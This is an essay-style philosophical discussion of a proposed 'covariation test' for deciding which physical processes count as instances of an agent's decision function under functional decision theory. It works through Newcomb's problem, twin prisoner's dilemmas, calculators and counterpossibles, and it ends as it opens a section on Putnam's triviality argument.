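# Identifying an agent's instances by what would change if its output were different

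## What the test says and why decision theory needs it

On some theories of rational choice, an agent should decide as if she were choosing the output of her own reasoning procedure everywhere that procedure runs. To follow such a theory, she has to know where it runs. Under one proposal, the covariation test, a physical process runs the agent's procedure if and only if the process would behave differently were the procedure's output different. No single paper fully defines the test, and its name is only a convenient label. The idea developed from functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two standard theories of choice.

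### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The usual starting point is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. The opaque box holds the $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box.

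People who would take both boxes point out that the million is either there or not, and in either case two boxes hold $1,000 more than one. Those who would take only one point out that one-boxers nearly always get the million. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which has no predictor, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

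Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are really one. Cooperating amounts to turning down a thousand dollars, and each player gets her million exactly when the other turns the thousand down, so each player's choice does the work of a forecast of the other's. The likeness between the players need not be close, either. Let R be the agent's degree of belief that the other player will match her, averaged over her two options, and let r be the ratio of the thousand to the million. Judged by what each choice is evidence for, declining the thousand comes out ahead whenever R exceeds (1 + r)/2. That is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. (Lewis himself would have taken the thousand however alike the players were.)

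Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good the news of each would be, so it favours taking one box and cooperating. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by what each would bring about. Neither the forecast nor the twin's choice is an effect of the agent's action, so CDT favours taking both boxes and defecting. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if her decision function gave a different output, and she takes one box and cooperates. But if a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, she departs from EDT and smokes, as a causal decision theorist would, because whether the lesion causes cancer does not depend on her function's output.

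In the twins' case, the agent reasons that if her function returns "cooperate", two people cooperate. That holds only if the other person computes the same function. If she mistakes a true twin for a stranger, she defects, the twin defects, and she leaves with $1,000 when she could have had a million. If she meets a stranger whose thinking is unrelated to hers and takes him for a twin, she cooperates and ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had defected, whatever he does. With these payoffs, missing a copy costs her 999 times as much as imagining one. Other payoffs would change that ratio, but an agent who is wrong about where her function runs can lose money through either mistake, even if she follows the theory perfectly.

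Causal decision theorists also have some reason to care about this. Neal defends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem that someone could stage today, but argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell itself apart from the original. A person deciding between the boxes might therefore be the simulation, whose choice causes the million to appear, so Neal concludes that CDT favours taking one box in this case. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such situations to be common among computer programs, which are easier to copy and predict than brains.

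### Functions, instances and dependence

A function pairs each input with one output. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing that output. Bubble sort and quicksort are different algorithms for the same function, since both put a list in order. Writers on FDT often use the two words interchangeably. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, for example, represents an agent's decision algorithm as a function and sets aside differences between algorithms with the same input-output pairs. This is mostly harmless for the covariation test, which depends on outputs. In a decision, the input is the agent's beliefs, goals and observations, and the output is an action.

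An instance is a physical process that runs the agent's algorithm. Her own brain is one, and a simulation of her on the predictor's computer would be another. Implementation is the relation between such a process and the abstract computation it carries out. Philosophers often explain this relation using a mapping, a rule that assigns computational states to physical states. On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if some mapping makes its physical changes of state mirror the computational ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* credits this account to Hilary Putnam. Critics reply that without limits on the mapping, nearly every system would implement nearly every computation.

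An agent's instances need not look alike. Lewis allowed that a pattern of bits, beads on an abacus or marks on paper might replicate him, if only "by way of some complicated isomorphism" (a correspondence that preserves structure). He did not say how complicated the isomorphism can be before something no longer counts as a replica, and a test for instances ought to settle that.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT, when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. This dependence requires neither a signal between the systems nor a shared past, so it would hold for two species that independently arrived at the same theory of choice.

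To reason about subjunctive dependence, an agent must consider logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output. The forum post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* gives the example of an agent who has read her own source code, knows that it returns X, and asks what would have happened if it had returned Y. The code returns X as a matter of logic, so her question is about a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause could not have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

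### From dependence to instances

The formal rule for FDT shows where the missing information goes. Write Pr for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed, V for the value of the outcome, and G for a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. She then chooses

FDT(Pr, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[ V | do( FDT(Pr, G, x) = a ) ].

The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything downstream of that variable in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent applies it to her physical action, whereas an FDT agent applies it to the output of her decision function.

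The better choice then depends on which arrows the graph contains. If an arrow runs from the function to the predictor's forecast, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Without that arrow, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the chance that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares require that the graph be given with the problem, and they call working out such graphs from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

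They do supply a condition that a correct graph must meet. When an agent compares two actions, she has to imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend on the output" of her procedure. This condition does not mention instances, so an agent with the right graph never has to ask which of its nodes are copies of her.

The covariation test classes as an agent's instances all the things that would change if its output were different. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, already hold that all instantiations of a function "counterfactually co-vary", meaning that if one copy gave a different output on some input, the others would too. The test adds the converse, that anything that would change in this way is an instance, and most of its problems will come from this addition.

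Stated formally, let A be the agent's function, a its actual output and a′ some alternative. Let B(P, z) stand for the behaviour of a physical process P in the scenario where A outputs z. Then

P is an instance of A if and only if B(P, a′) ≠ B(P, a).

In the twins example, if A returns "cooperate", the twin passes the test because it would have defected had A returned "defect". The coins in the twin's pocket fail because they would have been the same either way. After the choice, one side of the inequality, B(P, a), is what P actually did, and the other side is a logical counterfactual. Before the choice, the agent knows neither side and must compare two scenarios, one of which will turn out to have been impossible.

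### What the formula leaves unspecified

"Behaviour" could cover anything from a final choice to the position of every molecule. Reaching for one box stirs the air differently from reaching for two, so on the widest reading the air in the room would pass the test. The test therefore needs a definition of which features of P count as behaviour, and at what level of detail.

The test must also specify how large a change in probability counts. If a predictor errs 1% of the time, a different output from A would change the chance that the box is full from 0.99 to 0.01. If any difference counts, a process whose response probabilities shift by a thousandth is as much an instance as a perfect twin. A shift that small can matter to the decision, since an increase of just over a thousandth in the chance of a million dollars is worth more than a sure $1,000. This is where Lewis's 0.5005 comes from.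 (His figure concerns degrees of belief and the test concerns counterfactuals, but the arithmetic is the same.) A cut-off high enough to exclude weak correlates would therefore also exclude some that should affect the decision.

It is harder to say what stays fixed while the output changes. One can keep the function A and suppose that it returned something else, which is a counterpossible. Or one can suppose that the agent had run a different function that does return a′, which could easily have been true. Kocurek distinguishes these readings and argues that the second suits most human agents, who seldom know which function describes their own deliberation. Wolfgang Schwarz likewise asks why the agent should not just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses differently. The forum post *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* also focuses on the choice of source code,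 and ties subjunctive dependence to the correlations that remain after that choice.

The two readings may well give the same advice about Newcomb's problem, as Kocurek thinks they do, but they can give different results when used to identify instances. Imagine a twin on a distant planet whose way of thinking arose independently of the agent's. If A itself had returned something else, the twin would have acted differently, because she computes A. If the agent had merely run another function, nothing about the twin would need to change, so the test would not count her as an instance. Under this second reading, a twin copied from the agent might still count, depending on whether the imagined difference arose before or after the copying. The covariation test therefore seems to need the first, counterpossible reading, at least if it is to pick out everything that computes A. Even then, the instruction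 to "hold fixed whatever does not depend on A" gives little help to someone trying to find out what depends on A.

The test's result can also depend on the choice of a′. Suppose Newcomb's agent has a further option, taking only the transparent box. The predictor fills the opaque box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000, so she leaves it empty whether she predicts "both boxes" or "transparent box only". If the agent in fact takes both boxes, the predictor's behaviour does not vary when a′ is "transparent box only", but it does when a′ is "opaque box only". The obvious repair is to count P as an instance if at least one available alternative would change P's behaviour.

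A similar difficulty arises when copies of the agent receive different inputs. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and one copy sees a million dollars while another sees an empty box. They run the same function on different inputs. If the function's output for "full" changes but its output for "empty" stays the same, the copy that sees the empty box acts as before. One can run the test separately for each input, or use whole policies as the alternatives, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to formulate FDT itself over policies.

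### Three questions for every case

The test is useful to an agent only if some processes fail it. If every process passed, she would have to imagine the whole world changing with her choice, and she could not work out what any option was worth. Whether any process fails depends on how we make the choices about behaviour and background just described.

We need a standard from outside the test to judge whether it admits or excludes the wrong things. One standard is ordinary judgement about which things run a program. Another is how much money an agent makes by acting on the test's verdicts. By this standard, a verdict that leads her to defect against her own twin is bad, even if the definition behind it is natural. The two standards can conflict, because a process may matter to a decision even if most people wouldn't call it a copy of the agent.

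The test is circular if the only way to work out what would change is to know already where the copies are. The forum essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* avoids this problem by not defining an instance. Its agent starts from the action CDT favours, then looks for likely correspondences between her decision process and parts of the world, for example by comparing code or by feeding two systems many inputs to try to make them diverge. She weights each correspondence by its probability and acts on one only if doing so does better than the action CDT favours. This method lets her search for instances without a general account of what makes something an instance. The covariation test offers such an account, but it is not yet clear whether an agent could use it to search.

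## Two calculators and a scribe who copies the answer

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with pocket calculators, which are a good first case for the covariation test because the facts are clear. The function is addition, the inputs are 6288 and 1048, and hardly anyone would dispute that a working calculator adds them.

Suppose one calculator is in Paris and another, perhaps of a different design, is in Tokyo. Someone enters the same sum into each, and both show 7336. A scribe in Paris watches the display and writes down whatever appears. Both calculators happen to be pink.

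If the sum had come to 7337, the Tokyo calculator would have shown 7337, so it passes the test, but its colour fails because the casing would still have been pink. Yudkowsky and Soares use the colours to separate subjunctive dependence from mere correlation, since the Tokyo calculator would have stayed pink even if the scribe had bought a green one.

The two calculators need not share a history, and an earlier forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that even a shared history would not fully explain why they agree. Normally, once an observer knows everything about a common cause, one of its effects gives her no further information about another. For example, if someone seals one of two cards in an envelope bound for Mars and the other in an envelope bound for Venus, opening the first reveals what is in the second, but a person who watched the packing learns nothing new.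 By the same rule, an observer who knows the complete starting state of both calculators should learn nothing about the Tokyo display from the Paris one. Yet she does, unless she has already worked out the sum. The post concludes that she is still missing a common factor, the result of the abstract computation.

### The page and the money

The scribe's page also passes the test. If the sum had been 7337, the display would have shown 7337 and she would have copied it, which she can do without knowing how to add.

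The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor simulates the agent and fills the opaque box accordingly. If the agent's function had returned "both boxes", the simulation would have too, and the box would probably be empty. So the money passes the test, although banknotes don't run an algorithm. The page and the money are traces, which vary with the function's output only because an instance caused them to.

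Yudkowsky and Soares intend subjunctive dependence to cover the scribe, whom they use to illustrate that "causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence". They want it to do for FDT what causal dependence does for CDT, and a CDT agent already takes the effects of her act into account. The relation causes trouble only when the covariation test uses it to define instances. Every effect of an instance that varies with the function's output then counts as an instance too, including a photocopy of the scribe's page and the mood of whoever reads it.

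*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the relation more narrowly, as several implementations of one function having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". The scribe's page matches the display for a causal reason, so this wording would exclude it. But the wording applies to implementations, so a reader would need to know which things are implementations before using it to find them.

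### Having an agent "inside its computation"

In an online exchange with Chris Leong, the decision theorist Abram Demski defended the principle that anything that depends on you must have you "inside its computation". This principle makes traces look less anomalous. To calculate from the beginning what is on the scribe's page, someone would have to calculate what the Paris calculator did, because the calculator is in the page's past. Demski suggests that the principle generalises from ordinary effects to predictions and copies.

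Leong objected that the phrase mixes up a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a thing contains you if fully calculating it, including its history, involves calculating you. In the strong sense, we should treat it as containing a consciousness. The weak claim is easy to accept for the scribe's page, but it gives no reason to accept the strong one. Demski replied that the two senses might turn out to coincide, mainly because a single notion for both decision theory and questions about which observer one might be would be simpler than two. He found this idea appealing but was far from certain of it. He later said he wanted to defend the weaker claim, that a transcript of a conversation has the speaker somewhere in its computation but is not itself conscious.

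That is a large concession for the covariation test. Under Demski's principle, anything that depends on the agent's function has an instance in it or somewhere behind it, but need not be an instance itself. Even if the principle is true, someone who finds that the page passes the test must still follow the chain back from the page and decide where to stop.

### Holding everything else fixed

A natural repair, though not one that Yudkowsky and Soares or Demski propose, is to cut the chain. Let B(P, z | rest) stand for the behaviour of P in a scenario where the function A outputs z and every process outside P behaves as it actually does. Then

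P is an instance of A only if B(P, a′ | rest) ≠ B(P, a).

Suppose again that the sum is 7337, but keep the Paris display at 7336. The scribe copies the display, so she still writes 7336, and her page fails the test. The Tokyo calculator receives nothing from Paris, so it shows 7337 and passes. The money in Newcomb's problem also fails, because it stays the same if the simulation's result does.

This scenario is stranger than the original one, because it combines a false sum with a working calculator that does not show it. It is still easy to represent in a graph, since Pearl's "do" operator can set several variables at once. The repair is to count only the processes that the function has a direct arrow to. In everyday terms, someone who doubts the Paris display can get a second opinion about the sum by checking the Tokyo one. If she checks the scribe's page instead, she learns only what the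 Paris display showed.

The repair can also include a process that the original test wrongly excludes. For example, an auditor in Paris does the sum in her head, compares her answer with the display and writes "correct" or "incorrect". She does the addition as much as any calculator does. But if the sum had been 7337, she would have got 7337, the display would have shown 7337, and she would still have written "correct". She therefore fails the original test if her behaviour is what she writes. If the sum were 7337 but the display were kept at 7336, she would write "incorrect". So she passes if the new comparison replaces the old one, but fails if a process has to satisfy both.

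### Where one process ends

To use the repair, someone must first divide the world into processes. The Tokyo calculator passes if we treat it as one process. But inside it, an adder computes the sum and sends it to a display. If we treat these as two processes, the adder passes and the display fails, because the display would still read 7336 if the adder's signal were unchanged. The display is then a trace of the adder, as the page is a trace of the Paris calculator. The repair gives no reason to prefer either division.

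If we divide the calculator more finely, even the adder may no longer count as an instance. Suppose it adds as people do on paper, with one circuit for each column. The units circuit adds 8 and 8, records 6 and carries 1. The tens circuit adds 8, 4 and the carried 1, records 3 and carries 1. If the carried digits and all the other circuits stay as they are, the tens circuit would act differently only if 8 + 4 + 1 were something other than 13. Arguably no circuit responds to 6288 + 1048 as a whole, so at this level of detail the calculator contains no instance of that sum. With a coarser division, we could treat the Paris calculator, the scribe and her page as a single process, an office that does sums. The office passes the test, so the page is again part of an instance.

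Newcomb's problem has the same ambiguity. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a network with separate nodes for the predictor's forecast and the contents of the opaque box, and note that they could have merged the two. Under the repaired test, the box's contents fail if the nodes are separate and pass along with the forecast if they are merged. FDT recommends one-boxing either way, so someone drawing the graph to choose an act has no reason to care which version is right.

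Philosophers of causation face a similar difficulty. If we define causes by what interventions would change, X is a direct cause of Y when changing X would change Y with all the other variables in the model held fixed. If we add a variable between them, X may stop being a direct cause. People who build causal models accept this because they expect "direct" to have meaning only relative to a choice of variables. It is harder to accept that whether a copy of an agent exists depends on how someone draws a diagram.

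One could look instead for the smallest process that takes in the two numbers and outputs their sum. This seems to correctly pick out the adder. It leaves out each column circuit, which handles only one digit of each number, and it leaves out the display and the scribe, which both start from a finished answer. But to apply this rule we have to ask which function a process computes, and that is the question we were supposed to settle with the covariation test.

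Accounts of physical computation often begin with this question. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, takes a system's computational structure to be a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs that correctly describes both what the system does and what it would do. By this standard, the scribe computes only the function that returns whatever numeral it receives. We can find this out by asking what she would have written if someone had keyed in 6288 + 1049, without supposing any false arithmetic. To exclude arbitrary mappings, Tucker also requires, among other things, that the mapping reflect how the system's parts work together to produce its behaviour. He allows a part and the whole to compute different things. For example, a component may respond differently to three voltage ranges inside a device that distinguishes only two.

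### Broken calculators

Suppose the Tokyo display jams and shows 0 whatever the adder sends it. The calculator then fails the test, although the adder inside still gets the sum right. If the display had jammed at 7336, it would show the correct answer, but the calculator would still fail, because the test depends on what would have changed. On Tucker's distinction between part and whole, the adder computes addition and the calculator does not. The covariation test gives the same results if we apply it to the adder and the calculator separately. It would be a mistake to conclude from the whole device's failure that there is no instance inside it. Similarly, an agent could have a paralysed copy who reaches the same decision but cannot move, and someone who looked only at the copy's limbs would miss that instance.

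Yudkowsky and Soares mention another kind of fault, in which a cosmic ray strikes a calculator's circuitry and changes its output. They observe that the possibility of error weakens the connection between two calculators without eliminating it. That is right for someone who does not know whether a ray has struck. If one has, the result depends on what it did. Suppose it flips the last binary digit of the answer, so the display reads 7337 when the sum is 7336. Had the sum been 7338, the display would have read 7339, so the calculator passes even though its answer is wrong. If the ray instead wipes the answer and the display reads 0, the calculator fails, because the display would have read 0 whatever the sum was. Most people would probably describe both as calculators that were adding 6288 and 1048 when something went wrong.

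Both results assume that the ray also strikes in the imagined scenario. If we leave it out, both calculators pass for a bad reason, because removing the ray would change what each does even if the sum stayed the same.

To say that a calculator is adding badly, we need a standard for what it should do. The forum-style distinction between passing and failing doesn't include one. Tucker supplies it by separating the function a system actually computes, which depends on its internal structure, from the function it should compute, which depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions or its role in a larger system. A system miscomputes when the two differ. A calculator with a dead battery computes nothing, so it doesn't miscompute. A calculator with a permanently flipped digit does, because it computes a function similar to addition when it should compute addition. An error caused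 by a single cosmic ray is harder to classify, because Tucker simplifies his account by assuming that systems always do what their structure disposes them to do.

*The Importance of Miscomputation* argues that an adequate account of physical computation should make sense of errors such as the flaw in the floating-point unit of Intel's Pentium processor, which led to a recall. The covariation test, as it stands, does not make sense of such errors, but an FDT agent may not need it to. If a glitch makes her twin do something other than what she decides, her payoff depends on what the twin does, not on what it was supposed to do.

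### Choosing an act and counting copies

An agent who only wants to choose an act needs traces, and they are harmless to her. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post, treats the agent as a program S and notes that another program may call a subroutine that always gives the same output as S. S's choice then has "logical consequences" for everything that program goes on to do. The subroutine is a copy of the agent, but she may care only about what happens afterwards, such as how much money she gets in Newcomb's problem. If she built her scenarios with the repaired test and let only her instances change, she would imagine the forecast changing while the money stayed where it was, and she would take both boxes. She has to let the traces vary too, and it does not matter whether she calls them instances, because she is adding up the value of an outcome rather than counting her copies.

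This may be why *Naturalized induction*, another forum post, treats naturalized induction as a problem for EDT and CDT but not for logical decision theories such as FDT. The problem arises for an agent who regards herself as part of the physical world and has to locate herself in it. A CDT agent must therefore know which physical event is her act. An FDT agent needs to know what depends on her function's output, which is hard, but she can choose without knowing which of those things are her.

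Treating traces as instances of herself does cause harm when she counts the observers she might be. Suppose a fair coin determines how many records a clerk will make of her decision: none on heads, a thousand on tails. Under the self-indication assumption, one rule for reasoning about one's own place in the world, she should weight each possibility by the number of observers in it that she might be. If she counts only herself, she gives tails a probability of 1/2. If she also counts the records, there is one candidate under heads and 1,001 under tails, so she gives tails a probability of 1001/1002. She would then risk $1,000 to win $1 by betting on tails, even though the coin is fair.

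Leong argued in his exchange with Demski that an agent who changes her decision must update everything that depends on it, but that this does not mean she could be any of those things. A person in front of Newcomb's boxes may reasonably wonder whether she is the predictor's simulation, but she need not wonder whether she is the money, even though it also depends on her decision. By contrast, if nothing she values depends on what the paralysed copy decides, she can ignore it when she chooses between the boxes, but she cannot rule out that she is that copy and is about to find that she cannot move.

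## Calculators that compute different but related things

The calculators in Paris and Tokyo showed the same numeral, so they were obviously computing the same thing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes a pair for which this is less obvious. One is an ordinary calculator, and the other is a foreign calculator that is identical except that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one doesn't, and omits it when the ordinary one shows it. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

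If people in the foreign country use the minus sign as we do, their calculator adds the numbers and gives the negative of the answer, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If they write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, the calculators do the same thing in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no "deeper fact" that favours either description. There are only two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs.

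He considers this a serious problem for FDT. Even if Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent, the simulation runs the agent's algorithm only under some interpretations of its symbols. FDT recommends taking one box under those interpretations and both boxes under others, and he sees no principled way to choose between them. He expects the same problem for any account of when two algorithms are similar, or of when one process subjunctively depends on another.

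*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay critical of FDT, raises the case again. It adds that FDT's defenders can't say that two processes run the same algorithm whenever their outputs match, because they want to distinguish a shared algorithm from a mere correlation. The covariation test at least avoids this objection, since it depends on what would change if an output were different, not on whether outputs happen to match.

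### Why the notation makes no difference

Suppose 6288 + 1048 had been 7337. The ordinary calculator would have shown 7337 and the foreign one −7337. Both displays would have been different, so both calculators pass the test. We don't have to know what the minus sign means in the foreign country, because the test compares each calculator's actual physical display with the one it would have shown.

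The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling, meaning one that never gives two different outputs the same label. If r is such a relabelling, then

r(B(P, a′)) ≠ r(B(P, a)) exactly when B(P, a′) ≠ B(P, a).

We can also relabel the function we start from. Someone might insist that the ordinary calculator "really" computes negative sums in foreign notation. If she asks what would have happened if the negative sum had been −7337, she will get the same list of instances.

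This answers MacAskill's calculator case as he states it, since an agent who knows what would change need not settle whether two processes run the "same" algorithm. (His argument is stronger if any mapping at all is allowed, and he worries that part of the US economy might then match the agent's algorithm.)

A commenter on MacAskill's essay reached a similar result in a different way, saying that the calculators are "clearly isomorphic" and that this matters more than whether they are the same. If the agent says "two-box" and her simulation says "deux boîtes", she should compare the outcome in which they say "one-box" and "une boîte" with the one in which they say "two-box" and "deux boîtes". The commenter would ignore differences in weight, speed and power consumption between the agent and the simulation unless they affected the payoffs. This approach gives the agent a reason to prefer some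 interpretations over others, which MacAskill had said she lacked. However, she still has to find a translation between the two systems, which the covariation test does not require.

One reader of the June 2026 essay replied that the two calculators do run the same algorithm, because knowing what one shows helps you figure out what the other shows. The reader admitted that this criterion only works for calculations hard enough that a shortcut is worth having, but pointed out that an agent who is still deliberating does not yet know her own output. The reader then imagined a prisoner's dilemma between an agent written in C and a twin written in a language that is just like C with upper and lower case swapped. The agent can prove that translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does. If she assumes that she cooperates, she can therefore deduce that her twin does too,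 and likewise for defecting. Another reader appealed to the philosopher David Chalmers's account of implementation and called the calculators one algorithm with different labels.

### Devices that compute something else

Suppose an engineer in a country where the minus sign has its usual meaning builds a device to compute the negative of a sum. The device could be physically identical to the foreign calculator, so it passes too, because a test that ignores notation cannot distinguish a function from its negative. Most people would nevertheless say that the device does not compute addition.

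A lamp that lights up when the sum is even also passes, though its connection to the sum is looser. It is on for 7336 and would have been off for 7337. It would also have been on for 7338, but a process passes if at least one alternative output would change its behaviour, so any dependence on the function's output is enough. Requiring every alternative to make a difference would exclude the lamp, but it would also exclude Newcomb's predictor when taking only the transparent box is an option.

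It can be hard to say whether such a dependence exists. One negative-sum device might add 6288 and 1048 and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. This device contains an adder, and its display is a trace of the adder, like the scribe's page. Another device might first change the signs and then add −6288 and −1048. No part of this device ever adds 6288 and 1048, so it is unclear whether it would have shown −7337 if 6288 + 1048 had been 7337.

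(−x) + (−y) = −(x + y) is an elementary law of arithmetic. If we keep this law in the imagined scenario, the sum of the negative numbers changes too, and the device passes the test. If we instead keep that sum at −7336, the law no longer holds for these two numbers, and the device fails the test. The test includes no rule for choosing which to keep. The June 2026 essay raises this problem in general form. Its author cannot see how there could be a fact about what other mathematical functions would return in an impossible world where one function returned something different.

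MacAskill tried to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 and arrived at one without atoms or electrons. He reasoned that the laws of nature rest on mathematics, and that if one mathematical truth fails, either mathematics is radically different or, because everything follows from a contradiction, every mathematical statement is true. If he is right, everything passes the test, even the pink casing of the Tokyo calculator, because the casing would not exist in such a world.

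Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such worries that an FDT agent needs only a few counterpossibles, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function returned something else. They add that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This offers some reassurance for an agent who is still deliberating, since she is like someone who has not yet done the sum. The task is harder for someone who already knows that the answer is 7336, and for anyone who has to choose between −7336 and −7337 for the second device.

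### Two ways to add

To compute 6288 + 1048, one calculator might add column by column, while another starts at 6288 and counts up by one 1048 times. These are different algorithms for the same function. If the function had returned 7337 for these inputs instead of 7336, both calculators would have shown 7337.

We could instead suppose only that column addition had led to 7337. The calculator that counts would then still show 7336, so it would fail the test. The result therefore depends on whether "the algorithm's output" means the output of the function or of one procedure for computing it. So far A has been the agent's function, which gives the broader version of the test.

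An agent playing against a twin should prefer the broader version. If the twin weighs the same considerations in a different order but always reaches the same decision, the agent loses a million dollars by treating her as a stranger. But the agent has to find out that they compute the same function. In the comments on the June essay, one reader noted that we can prove that bubble sort and quicksort put every list in the same order without comparing their outputs case by case. However, an agent may have a twin and be unable to prove it, because, as another reader pointed out, no general method can decide whether two programs compute the same function. Such a method would also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

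Programs that compute slightly different functions are harder still. Suppose a version of quicksort swaps two items at the end one time in a hundred. The first reader called it very similar to bubble sort, which seems right, but the covariation test doesn't measure similarity. The June 2026 essay raises the same problem for brothers, near-exact copies of a person and successive versions of an AI model, and expresses doubt that anything other than statistical correlation could measure how similar their algorithms are.

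The essay also describes what its author calls a paradox. You play a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to you at every moment until the game, and she defects. You should then defect as well. But if you both defect, you seem to be running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect.

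This loop depends on treating algorithms as the same whenever their choices match. The covariation test instead depends on whether her choice would have changed with your function's output. If she would have cooperated had your function returned "cooperate", then she is your twin, and her defection means that your function returns "defect" too. You could never have cooperated while she defected. If she would have defected anyway, she is not an instance of you in this game, however alike you were before, and you should defect. The test breaks the loop, although you may not know which case you are in.

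### A step inside a longer calculation

Soares gives an example in which two calculations share a step. You use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and you place a bet based on the answer. Later, he uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, which includes checking whether 7 divides it. He finds it odd to say that his longer calculation caused your bet.

The test supports his view. 1331 is 11 × 11 × 11, so it is not prime, and 7 does not divide it. If it had been prime, 7 still would not have divided it, and your calculator would have shown the same answer. So your calculation is not an instance of his.

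In the other direction, the verdict depends on what we count as behaviour. Suppose his calculator tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and stops when it finds a divisor. If 7 had divided 1331, it would have stopped at 7 instead of 11, but it would have displayed "not prime" either way. So his calculation counts as an instance of yours if we look at its steps, but not if we look only at its answer.

With 1337, which is 7 × 191, the results are different even though the programs are the same. If 7 had not divided 1337, his calculator would have found no divisor and displayed "prime", so his calculation passes even if we look only at the answer. Yours may pass as an instance of his as well, because if 1337 had been prime, 7 could not have divided it. To avoid this, we would have to change the conclusion of his calculation while leaving its earlier steps alone, as Pearl's "do" operator does. We would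 then be imagining a prime number that 7 divides.

Soares distinguishes a person from the part of them that makes a decision. He regards himself as a longer calculation wrapped around a simple decision algorithm. Suppose he and another person each have to choose between hunting a stag, which takes two people, and hunting a hare alone. They may do the same small calculation and reach the same answer even though they have little else in common. But if each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, their drawings would probably differ. In his view, the shared calculation determines both hunters' choices, and neither hunter controls the other.

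An agent therefore has to decide which function is hers before she applies the test. If A is the small calculation about stags and hares, the other hunter passes. If A is everything her mind does, and its output is a choice and a drawing, changing only the drawing would not affect him. He still passes under the rule that one alternative is enough, because some alternatives also change the choice, even though he is hardly a copy of her whole mind.

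### What the agent has to know

The test therefore picks out a family of processes whose behaviour is linked to the output of the agent's function, rather than an algorithm or a single function. The family includes faithful copies, devices that reverse the answer, lamps that respond to one feature of it, and longer calculations that use it as a step.

To choose an act, an agent needs to know about this whole family and how each member would change. Suppose she plays the prisoner's dilemma against a machine that runs her function and then makes the opposite move. If she cooperates, the machine defects and she gets nothing. If she defects, it cooperates and she gets $1,001,000. The machine passes the test just as a twin would, because its output would change if hers did. An agent who therefore took it for a twin would cooperate and get nothing.

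Whether there is a reversal matters in this case, but the ambiguity in MacAskill's example does not return. The relevant facts are which move the machine makes and how much money the agent receives, and neither depends on how anyone reads the machine's symbols. If someone swaps the button labels without changing the wiring, the agent's best choice stays the same.

Some members of the family make no difference to her choice. Let X be her output, 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect", and let Y be the answer, also 1 or 0, to an unrelated problem that she cannot solve. Someone puts a million dollars in a box if exactly one of X and Y is 1. With Y fixed, a different X would change what is in the box, so the box passes the test. But if she thinks Y is equally likely to be 1 or 0, she expects half a million dollars whatever she does. The box also fails the criterion that knowing one output should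 help you figure out the other. In this case, that criterion is the better guide to what she can use.

Demski replied to MacAskill that, for reasons beyond choosing an act, he needs there to be a fact about which computation a physical process runs. He thinks that whether an organism suffers depends on it, as do questions about which observer one might be. He also compared logical counterfactuals to a Bayesian's probabilities, which can differ from person to person, though he granted that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. An agent might accept this subjectivity when choosing a move, but it is harder to accept when she wonders whether she is the person in the room or the computation inside the machine that reverses her answer. For that question the reversal is irrelevant, and what matters is whether the machine goes through her reasoning before it moves. A machine that got her answer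 from a wire and reversed it would also pass the test, because its move would change if her output did.

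## The rock that is said to run every program

MacAskill's two calculators differ only in how people read a minus sign. His worry becomes more serious if we may translate a system's physical states into computational ones in any way we like. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that, given that freedom, every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A rock would run the agent's algorithm and every other. Philosophers call such arguments triviality arguments.

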